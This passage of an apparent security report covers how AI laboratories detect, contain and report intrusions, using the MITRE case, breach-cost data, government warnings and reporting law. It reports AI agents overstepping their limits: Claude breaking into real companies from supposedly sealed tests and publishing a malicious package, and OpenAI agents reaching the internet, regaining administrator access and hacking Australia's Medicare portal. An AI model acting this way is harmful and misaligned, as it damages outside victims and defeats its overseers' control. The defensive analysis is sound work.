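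These discoveries make it harder to rely on what OpenAI says about how much its monitoring would detect, though they don't refute its claim, which concerns only the days before the July breach. OpenAI had reviewed millions of transcripts, with outside help and weeks to do it, and outsiders still found activity that it had missed or not fully described. A live monitor has to make the same judgements in minutes, without knowing in advance which runs will matter.

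## Recovering from an intrusion found late

A laboratory that finds an intruder months after the break-in has to lock them out and determine what they read, what they changed and how many other ways in they prepared. The records it has to work from are usually incomplete.

In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had to recover from an intrusion it had found late. Spies had entered NERVE, an unclassified network where MITRE's researchers store data, run computing jobs and build prototypes. NERVE served a purpose similar to that of an AI laboratory's network. MITRE was an unlikely victim, since it maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods.

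### Three months inside MITRE's research network

The intruders got in through two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access device, before Ivanti had a fix for either. They took over the sessions of people who had already logged in, so MITRE's multi-factor authentication didn't stop them. The dates below come from SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* and Crumpton and Clancy's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024), the last of MITRE's three posts about the intrusion.

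| Date | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Intruders enter NERVE | 0 |
| 4 January 2024 | They explore the network and log in to several accounts | 4 |
| 5 January | They take control of the system that runs the virtual machines | 5 |
| 7 January | They install backdoors, including BRICKSTORM | 7 |
| 10 January | The two flaws become public | 10 |
| 19 January | They take data out | 19 |
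| Mid-February to mid-March | They keep their access but fail to reach other systems | About 46 to 75 |
| April | MITRE discovers them | 92 to 110 |

The intruders took the data at least 73 days before MITRE discovered the intrusion. MITRE's best chance to prevent the theft was probably between 10 and 19 January, when it had reason to suspect every network behind an Ivanti device. Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said in its announcement (MITRE, 2024) that MITRE had taken every action the supplier and the government recommended, and that these were clearly not enough. Repairing an entry device doesn't remove an intruder who is already in the network behind it, so when a flaw in such a device becomes public, a laboratory should search the network as well as repair the device.

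MITRE's announcement says that staff detected suspicious activity but doesn't describe it. MITRE took all of NERVE offline, brought in outside experts, contacted the authorities and began arranging other ways for researchers to collaborate. It found no sign that the intruders had reached its main office network or its partners' systems. After working with law enforcement and the security firm CrowdStrike, MITRE closed its internal investigation and attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state group.

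The hardest footholds to find were virtual machines that the intruders had created. Each physical server in NERVE ran a hypervisor, the program that starts and supervises virtual machines, and a central console listed the machines that administrators had registered. The intruders created theirs directly on the hypervisors, so the console never listed them. These machines could reach both the internet and the administrators' part of the network, and a line in a startup script launched them again whenever the server restarted. Rebuilding every machine on the console's list would not have removed the intruders.

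Crumpton and Clancy recommend comparing the machines that are registered with those each hypervisor is actually running. Any machine that is running but not registered needs investigating. They also recommend secure boot, which checks a server's startup process for unauthorised changes.

### Preserving evidence and dating the entry

Staff should first suspend automatic deletion, which on a research network affects sandboxes and temporary folders as well as old logs. They should then copy each suspect machine's memory, followed by its disks. The memory must be copied before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart erases running programs and any keys they were using. Investigators also need laptops and accounts from outside the network, since an intruder who has been inside for months may be reading the laboratory's chat.

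Investigators date the entry by working backwards from whatever gave the intruder away. Suppose staff find a connection to a spy's server in October. Records of name lookups show that an evaluation machine first tried to reach this server on 3 June. The same machine's login records show an unfamiliar session from a contractor's laptop on 29 May. Each discovery gives investigators something new to search for, and they continue until they find nothing in older records.

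The intruder may have entered before the earliest trace that investigators find. MITRE first believed its intrusion had begun in early January, then found evidence from 31 December. If the earliest trace falls on the first day of the surviving logs, the intrusion almost certainly began before then.

Investigators next list what the intruder could have reached. They start with one compromised machine and write down every credential stored or used on it after the entry date. They add every machine those credentials open, then the credentials on those machines, and continue until the list stops growing. The list may be long, because patient intruders gather credentials as they move through a network, according to NCSC's *Lurking danger*, a New Zealand government case study. It will also include many credentials and machines the intruder never touched. Staff should still replace every credential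 on it, because each replacement usually takes minutes. Rebuilding machines takes longer, so staff can start with those the intruder used or had administrator rights on, and inspect the others.

### Removing every foothold at once

It is usually better to finish listing the intruder's footholds and then remove them all together than to close each one as staff find it. Closing one warns the intruder while he still has others. The BRICKSTORM intruders usually kept two or more compromised devices in reserve, and OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within two days of the July repair.

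Waiting is also risky, because the intruder keeps working. In the earlier example, a daily quota limited outbound traffic to 50 GB, so a thief could take a compressed 144 GB copy of the weights in three days. A laboratory that spends a week on its list without further protection may lose the weights before it finishes. Staff should block outbound traffic from checkpoint storage immediately, even though the intruder may notice. If the intruder is a group of AI agents that acts within minutes, staff should cut off everything at once and investigate afterwards.

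At an agreed hour, staff cut all outside connections, end every open session, disable the accounts on the list and isolate the machines. They should replace signing keys before passwords and tokens, because anyone with an old signing key can make new tokens. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access this way. Taking the entire network offline, as MITRE did, is the simplest method. For the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example, two days offline would waste $1.2 million of computing time.

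Rebuilding should start with the login system and the build pipeline, since a compromise in either would spread to every machine rebuilt after it. Staff need to install software from backups made before the intruder got in or from fresh supplier copies, because later backups may contain the backdoor. They can copy researchers' data to the new machines once they have checked it, but should rebuild programs from checked source code.

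### Deciding what to assume where logs are missing

Investigators may report "no evidence of theft" after a full search of complete records or after a search of records that start too late to show it. Managers need to know which, because the finding is reassuring only if a theft would have left a trace in records that still exist and that the intruder couldn't alter.

| What the intruder could reach | Evidence that would clear it | Assumption without that evidence |
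|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Complete records of reads or outbound traffic for the whole stay | He has a copy |
| Credentials | None worth waiting for | He has them |
| Saved checkpoints | A match with a hash he couldn't alter | He may have changed them |
| Training data and code | A match with copies from before he entered | Every run that used them is suspect |
| Safety test results | The same result on a clean machine | Nobody should base a release on them |

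Outbound records can sometimes show that the weights weren't taken over the network, even if the storage logs are missing. Suppose firewall logs cover every exit for the intruder's whole stay and show 30 GB of unexplained traffic. A compressed copy of 144 GB couldn't have left that way, at least with the compression researchers have demonstrated so far.

### Checking checkpoints and repeating training

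Staff can check whether a checkpoint has been altered by comparing its current hash with the one they recorded when they saved the file, since changing even one weight changes the hash. This check is reliable only if they kept the recorded hash where the intruder couldn't replace it.

The longer an intruder stays, the more checkpoints there are to verify. If a training run saves one each week, an intruder who stays 17 weeks, close to Mandiant's median for espionage, leaves 17 to verify. One who stays 14 days, close to the median for all intrusions, leaves two. Hashing itself is not much of a burden. At 2 TB each and a reading speed of 1 GB per second, 17 checkpoints take about nine and a half hours and two take just over an hour.

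A matching hash shows only that a checkpoint file hasn't changed since staff recorded its hash. If the intruder altered the training data in week 3, the week 4 checkpoint contains the effects, and its hash will still match. Staff therefore also have to compare the training data and code with copies from before the intrusion.

If they can't, they may have to repeat the training. A week on the same cluster costs $4.2 million, so repeating 17 weeks would cost about $71 million and repeating two, $8.4 million. Staff can sometimes narrow down when the tampering began. If they know what it does, for example that it makes the model write flawed code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, they can test the middle checkpoint to learn which half of the range contains the first bad one, then repeat the process within that half. This finds the first bad checkpoint among 17 in at most five tests, provided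 that the effect persists once it appears.

For suspect runs where nobody has found any tampering, a simple comparison helps:

repeat the run if (chance of tampering) × (harm from using a tampered result) > cost of repeating

With a 1% chance of tampering, repeating a $4.2 million week of training is worthwhile only if a tampered model would do more than $420 million of harm. That might be true of a model that all the laboratory's later products will be based on, but not of an abandoned experiment. At the same odds, a safety test that costs $2,000 is worth repeating if an error would do more than $200,000 of harm, so staff should repeat nearly all the tests that support a release. They should also look for models trained on a suspect model's output, because those models may have inherited its faults.

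### Searching old records for what nobody noticed

MITRE's comparison of two lists is an example of threat hunting. It starts from the guess that an intruder is running virtual machines that the console doesn't list, and defenders can confirm this by checking the hypervisors' own lists. A retrospective review applies the same method to old records, often after somebody else has disclosed an intrusion.

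Anthropic carried out a large review of this kind in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic wanted to know whether its own model, Claude, had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

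These intrusions came from a laboratory rather than entering one. The tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the case is not evidence of how well the company protects its weights. It is relevant here because it shows how long an intrusion can go unnoticed when a complete record of it already exists.

Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, it published a malicious software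 package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a sixth run, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, 85 to 114 days after the earliest. It notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

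Nobody looked for about three months, and once somebody did, the discovery took about a day. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Reading a small sample of transcripts probably wouldn't have helped, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one of the six. Even a daily search of every transcript would have been too late to stop the malicious package, but it would have let the victims replace their stolen credentials months earlier.

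Anthropic's review was probably fast because its question was narrow. Software can search for signs that a sealed test reached an outside address, whereas deciding whether a model did anything wrong requires judgement about every run. But a narrow search can miss other problems. The review covered cybersecurity tests, so it couldn't rule out similar events in other kinds of work.

Broader reviews have produced far larger numbers. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, these include sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and failed attempts. Some came from tests that resemble red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave.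 Most of the incidents have caused no known harm.

The total therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's three incidents, which were all successful intrusions into real organisations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. At a rate of 2%, a million runs would produce 20,000. The newspaper adds that the true total could be much higher than reported.

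A backlog of this size delays the discovery of serious cases. Assessing 20,000 incidents at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about a year for six people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been slower than it wanted partly because it was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*). Reading one petabyte at 1 gigabyte per second takes more than 11 days, before any analysis. Laboratories should first examine incidents in which a model reached an outside system or obtained someone's credentials, because the victims can't protect themselves until they know.

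### What IBM's cost figures can and cannot show

Many companies use IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study to justify spending on faster detection. The 2026 edition gives an average cost of $4.99 million per breach, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it.

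According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took an average of 183 days to discover a breach and another 64 to contain it. Breaches discovered and contained in less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, or 31% more. This comparison reflects containment time as well as discovery time, so a breach that staff discovered after 150 days and contained after another 60 would count among the longer ones.

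IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) comes closer to separating the two periods, because it groups breaches by who revealed them:

| Who revealed the breach | Average days to discovery | Average days to containment | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own security team | 172 | 52 | $4.18 million |
| A well-meaning outsider | 190 | 63 | $4.43 million |
| The attacker | 183 | 75 | $5.08 million |

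Organisations discovered breaches a week sooner when attackers revealed them than when outsiders did, but the breaches attackers revealed cost $650,000 more. In these three groups, cost rises with time to containment but not with time to discovery. Extortion may explain some of this, since attackers who reveal a breach often want money and have reason to do visible damage.

For the 2025 edition, researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations and asked for estimates of four kinds of cost: detection and escalation, notification, the response afterwards, and lost business. They left out very small and very large breaches and studied ones involving 2,960 to 113,620 records. IBM acknowledges that the sample wasn't scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error, and that omitted variables might explain some of the results.

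SecureWorld attributes the $1.33 million gap almost entirely to speed. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls the link a strong correlation, and the evidence supports no stronger claim, because difficult breaches may both last longer and cost more. In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, breaches of data spread across several environments took 276 days and cost $5.05 million, while those of data on an organisation's own premises took 217 days and cost $4.01 million.

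This could produce the whole gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose simple breaches always cost $4 million and complex ones always cost $6 million, however long they last. If 80% of the fast group are simple and 80% of the slow group are complex, the averages are $4.4 million and $5.6 million. These are very close to IBM's figures, but finding a breach sooner would save nothing in this example.

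Part of the correlation also comes from what the study counts as a cost. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), detection, escalation and lost business make up 63% of the cost. Detection and escalation include the investigation, so a longer investigation raises the total even if the intruder does nothing more. The same article converts the average cost into $1,100 an hour, roughly the total divided by the hours in 183 days. This average doesn't measure the cost of one more hour's delay, because much of the expense, such as notifying customers, would arise even if staff found the breach immediately.

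In IBM's yearly averages, the time to discover and contain a breach fell from 287 days in 2021 to 258 in 2024, but the cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. Delay may still do harm, though IBM's data can't show how much money a faster team would save, because inflation and other factors clearly affect the cost too.

For an AI laboratory, the larger problem is that the study omits the losses the laboratory has most reason to fear. It measures breaches by the number of records, mainly personal information, and the 2025 edition puts stolen intellectual property at $178 per record, a unit that makes no sense for a checkpoint. It counts the victim's spending and lost business, but not a rival state's gain from a copied model or the harm to other people if a thief uses the model for cyberattacks. Even the computing time for the 90-day training run in the earlier example would cost $54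 million, about 11 times the average cost of a breach in IBM's study. A laboratory that used the $1.33 million gap to set its budget for protecting weights would spend far too little.

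## Working with government and reporting a breach

A laboratory may first learn of an intrusion from someone outside it. Outsiders told the victim in about a third of Mandiant's cases. They can include police and intelligence agencies, which sometimes see parts of an attack that no victim can.

### How a government can find an intruder first

Intruders often attack many organisations through the same server. Each victim sees only its own connections to that server, but an agency that takes control of it can see everyone's. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. French police had gained access to the server that sent the program its commands, so investigators could tell which computers were contacting it. The department said that owners of computers infected with PlugX typically didn't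 know they were infected.

Sharing a discovery can help even when the agency has no access to the server. Suppose one group attacks 40 organisations through the same server, and each has a 5% chance of noticing in any month. A laboratory relying only on itself would take 20 months on average to notice, but there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) that at least one of the 40 notices in the first month. If that organisation tells the government, and the government passes on the server's address, the other 39 can search their logs for it the same day. Security staff call such an address an indicator, a detail that reveals a particular intruder's presence.

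This arithmetic holds only if the intruder reuses servers, and the most careful ones don't. Yoder and colleagues saw no reuse of server names between BRICKSTORM victims, and OpenAI's agents also relied on single-use addresses. In such cases, a description of the intruders' methods is more useful. For example, MITRE's advice to look for virtual machines missing from the console would work against any group that hides in the same way.

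A government warning can also come late. In November 2023, the FBI called a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that it probably had intruders in its network. The security firm Dragos, which helped the utility, later found that a Chinese state group had been inside for more than 300 days. A laboratory that waited for a warning that late would have lost its model weights months before the call, even if the thief could copy only 1 Mbit/s.

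Warnings about criminals can come faster than warnings about patient spies, who give researchers much less to notice. CISA collects tips from researchers who see the early stages of a ransomware attack, and in 2023 it sent more than 1,200 warnings based on such tips. The victim then has hours or days to act before the criminals lock its files.

### What agencies offer laboratories

The FBI investigates intrusions and warns victims it finds while investigating other cases. Any American laboratory can contact it, as Hugging Face did in July.

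CISA offers free scans of systems exposed to the internet and can send staff to hunt for intruders at an organisation's request. The scans would help find an unpatched remote-access device, but not an intruder who has already got in through it.

The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Its public work is mainly guidance, written with allied agencies, on deploying AI systems and protecting their data. The NSA separately gives defence contractors information about attackers and a DNS service that blocks known malicious addresses. A laboratory with a defence contract should ask whether it qualifies and whether the DNS service could cover its research network.

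Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning. British organisations register their network addresses and domain names, and the centre alerts them when any of these appear in reports of malicious activity. The centre also contacts victims individually. It reported 542 such notifications in its 2024 annual review, up from 258 the year before.

The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI) and Britain's **AI Security Institute** mostly test models. In 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This example shows product testing in practice, but neither body watches a laboratory's network for intruders.

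The utility's case and the warning totals show that agencies find intruders on other organisations' networks. There is no public example of an agency finding one on an AI laboratory's research network. Such cases may exist, since agencies and laboratories both have reasons to keep quiet about them, but a laboratory can't plan on being warned.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies and agencies would exchange warnings. Banks and electricity companies have had similar centres for years. The AI centre doesn't appear to have opened.

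*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that a different body, Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents took their last action at Hugging Face. Gold Eagle collects software flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and helps suppliers repair them. Taking part is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle could help repair a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package mirror, and so remove a way in. But it doesn't share information about intruders, so a laboratory wouldn't learn from it that one was already in its network.

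Responsibility within the US government is also unsettled. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to give AI this status, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services. Since then, the White House has set up an AI task force, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of it. A laboratory may lose hours if it waits until a crisis to find out whom to call.

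### Why warnings and reports don't get through

Classification slows warnings from government. An agency may know from an intercepted message that a group is inside a laboratory's network, but a detailed warning could reveal how it knows. It may therefore send only an address and a date, or wait until it can obtain the same fact from a less sensitive source. A laboratory can reduce this problem by having a few security staff with government clearances, though they may not be free to tell colleagues why a server needs rebuilding.

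The risk of liability discourages laboratories from reporting breaches to the government. Logs can contain employees' personal data, and a description of a breach can become evidence in a lawsuit. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to share signs of an attack and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. Congress set the law to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), so a laboratory's lawyers should check its current status before relying on it. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed ways to let infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but the discussion created no new protection.

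Reluctance to report a breach may be the largest obstacle, and OpenAI provides an example. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

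That belief may have been right, but it was a poor reason not to call the FBI. A company that sees one intrusion has little to compare it with, whereas the FBI might have recognised the same methods or addresses from another case. The stolen discussions also contained algorithmic insights, which a rival state could use if the thief later sold them, even if he had acted alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

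A laboratory can settle much of this before an intrusion. It can register its network addresses with the warning services, give agencies a phone number that someone answers at night, and agree with its lawyers on which logs staff may hand over without further approval.

### What a laboratory must report

The table covers the main rules that could require an AI laboratory to report a breach. All are public legal texts except the EU Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

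| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does theft of weights alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning that the model was involved in such a breach | Yes |
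| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, unless it results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning of it | Probably not |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, CIRCIA (not yet final) | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it happened | Probably |
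| US stock-market disclosure, Form 8-K | A cyber incident that the company judges material to investors | 4 business days after that judgement | Yes, if it is material |

The EU Code is the clearest on weights because it lists their exfiltration as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Only the Act applies to a company that didn't sign. The Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, and copied weights cause none of these harms until somebody uses them.

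California takes the same approach more explicitly. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, only if death or bodily injury follows. If a spy agency copied a model and kept it for its own research, the law would probably never require a report. New York's original bill was broader, covering theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought its terms close to California's, which is why the table has "probably not".

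CIRCIA would cover more, generally applying to any company above the small-business limit in one of 16 sectors, including information technology, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). An incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, as the theft of a laboratory's best model very likely would. But CISA missed its September target for publishing the rule and sent it for White House review on 1 October. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes that the final text will settle who is covered and that the duties don't apply until the rule takes effect. National Law Review expected it to take effect in early 2027.

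The stock-market rule applies only to companies with publicly traded securities, so it covers Google's parent company but not a privately held laboratory. The US Attorney General can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety, and a disclosure about stolen weights could easily qualify.

None of these rules specifically mentions algorithmic insights. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, the only publicly known theft of a leading laboratory's design secrets by an outside hacker, would probably trigger no report in California or New York today, since the hacker took no weights and hurt nobody. The EU Code would cover it only if it counted as a serious breach involving a model. CIRCIA might cover it if the theft of discussions about unpublished designs counted as a substantial enough loss. OpenAI might therefore still be able to keep such an intrusion private.

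### When the clock starts

Nearly all these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or forms a belief about it, so a laboratory with worse monitoring can have fewer legal duties. Suppose two laboratories that signed the EU Code each have a similar checkpoint stolen on the same day. One discovers the theft after 10 days and has to report it by day 15. The other has no alert on checkpoint reads, so it never discovers the theft and never has to report it.

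Reporting deadlines that start later leave more room for delay. A listed company has four business days to report an incident after judging it material, however long ago the alert came. It must make that judgement without unreasonable delay after discovery, but an investigation of old logs can reasonably take weeks.

A laboratory that avoids looking for intrusions takes a legal risk, because a stolen model may turn up elsewhere and regulators would then ask why the laboratory hadn't noticed. It also loses any chance to stop the intruder before the theft is complete. Still, the rules do little to reward a laboratory for finding an intrusion it could have missed, so a cynical manager might conclude that it is safer not to look.

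A duty to detect would have to come from somewhere else in the law, and the existing provisions are mostly weak:

- **California** requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must follow what they publish, but the law doesn't say how good the monitoring has to be.
- **CIRCIA**, as proposed, would make companies keep records of a reported incident for two years. It doesn't require them to have recorded anything before they discovered it.
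- **US stock-market rules** require an annual description of a company's processes for identifying cyber risks, if it has any.
- **The EU AI Act** requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure that holds them, without defining adequate.

The EU Code is more specific. Its security measures include intrusion-detection tools on networks and devices, and a team that monitors and responds to alerts, though companies may choose other measures that achieve the same goal. A binding 2024 regulation under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law also requires cloud and data-centre providers to use tools that monitor and log activity to detect incidents. This may cover a company that rents machines to a laboratory, but not necessarily the laboratory itself.

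Two European texts call for detection in some form, but neither sets a maximum dwell time. A company could install every tool on the list and still take 400 days to notice an intruder. The US federal logging rules don't fill this gap, because they apply to government agencies.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Although the intrusion came from the laboratory and the victim was the government, the case shows how much each kind of delay can contribute.

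OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It found that it could run commands on the server through the reporting page without an account or password. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

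Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The breach occurred early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
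| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's disclosure becomes public | 97 |

Senior Australian officials learned of the breach after 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least 29 more to report it to the Australian government, where the report took another nine days to reach senior officials. OpenAI found the breach only in a review of old agent runs, which it started after the Hugging Face intrusion.

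Services Australia apparently did not detect the breach itself. OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government therefore set out to investigate its own failure as well as OpenAI's, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Victims of a laboratory's agents may have no better monitoring than the laboratory, and can't be expected to catch what it misses.

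OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. It arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and staff saw it in a daily check about 35 hours later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical staff. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he accepted they should have contacted ministers directly. Such an inbox is a reasonable place to report a flaw, but not a breach. A call to the Australian Signals Directorate, which takes cyber incident reports at any hour, would probably have saved several days.

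The 29 days at OpenAI mattered more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company had waited to learn more facts, and that Kwon told the hearing it was better to inform a victim even with partial information. He was right, because a short first message takes little effort. It needs to include the system affected, the time, the addresses the agent used and a person to call. The victim can then preserve its logs, which may otherwise expire while the laboratory finishes its report.

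Probably no rule in the table obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have made the warning due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. The EU Code's five-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by 24 days, and California's fifteen-day deadline by 14. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

OpenAI says it has since shortened that period too. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off when one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The week before, he said, OpenAI had warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. One case reported by the company itself is weak evidence, but 48 hours is a large improvement on 83 days, and a reporting deadline alone could not have produced it.

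Australia has responded by accepting all 18 recommendations of a government review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review itself creates no duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans a regulator and national standards with financial penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, though the reporting deadline was still unclear.

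That protection would give laboratories a reason to report breaches, but they must detect them first. The planned standards would also require security controls at every stage of a model's development, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). If these controls include real-time monitoring of agents that can reach the internet, the rules could shorten the 54 days as well as the 29.

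## Testing whether monitoring works

Services Australia did not know its monitoring had missed an intruder until OpenAI told it. A laboratory can find gaps in its monitoring earlier by arranging attacks on its own network.

### Four kinds of test

In an announced exercise, attackers and defenders work through an intrusion together, one step at a time. After each step, the defenders check whether it was logged and whether an alert fired. This finds missing logs with little effort, so it suits a new monitoring system. It is a poor test of how quickly defenders would notice a real intrusion, because they already expect the attack.

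A red team is a group of hired attackers who try to break in by any means the laboratory permits. If only two or three managers know the dates, the exercise also tests whether analysts notice an alert, believe it and act on it. Those managers must be reachable at any hour, in case staff are about to stop a training run or call the FBI because of the test. The red team should steal a decoy, such as a 2 TB file of random numbers stored and protected like a checkpoint, because copying real weights would create a new risk. Some exercises should begin with a valid employee account. Otherwise the team may spend most of its time getting in, and the laboratory will learn nothing about detecting insiders.

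A planted event tests a single alarm and the people who respond to it. For example, a member of the security team uses a decoy credential at three on a Sunday morning and times how long somebody takes to react. A laboratory can run a test like this every month.

Automatic probes are programs that regularly perform a harmless version of a suspicious action and check that the alert reaches the person on duty. They catch alarms that have failed without anyone noticing. A software update might rename a field in a log, so that a rule searching for the old name never fires again. A daily probe would find such a fault after half a day on average, compared with six months for a yearly exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar failure, which lasted eleven months. Those filters look for misuse of a model rather than for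 intruders, but a daily test request sent the same way as the contractors' chats would probably have exposed the gap. OpenAI is adding automated probes after its July incident.

### What to record

Each exercise should produce four measurements:

- **Share of steps detected:** the steps that raised an alert, divided by the steps attempted.
- **Time to first alert:** from the attacker's first step to the first alert.
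- **Time to a human decision:** from that alert until somebody decides to act on it.
- **Time to containment:** from that decision until the attacker can do no more.

The three times add up to the whole period the attacker had, which is roughly D + R in Schwartau's rule.

Suppose a red team replays the invented theft in nine steps, starting at 9:00 on Monday. A burst of searches in the code repository raises the first alert at 19:00. An analyst decides to act on it at 7:00 on Wednesday, and staff shut the team out three hours later, 49 hours after the test began. The team started copying the decoy at 9:00 on Tuesday at 100 Mbit/s and would have finished at 5:00 on Thursday, so the theft failed. At 1 Gbit/s, the copy would have finished on Tuesday afternoon. The alert waited 36 of the 49 hours for a decision, so this laboratory would gain more from having somebody read alerts in the evening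 than from a faster detector.

If four of the nine steps raised an alert, the share detected is 44%. Which four also matters, because an alert on the first stolen token gives staff far more time to respond than one on the last piece of the checkpoint. For each missed step, staff should check whether the logs contain any trace of it. If they do, staff need to add an alert rule that catches it. Otherwise, they need to start logging that activity.

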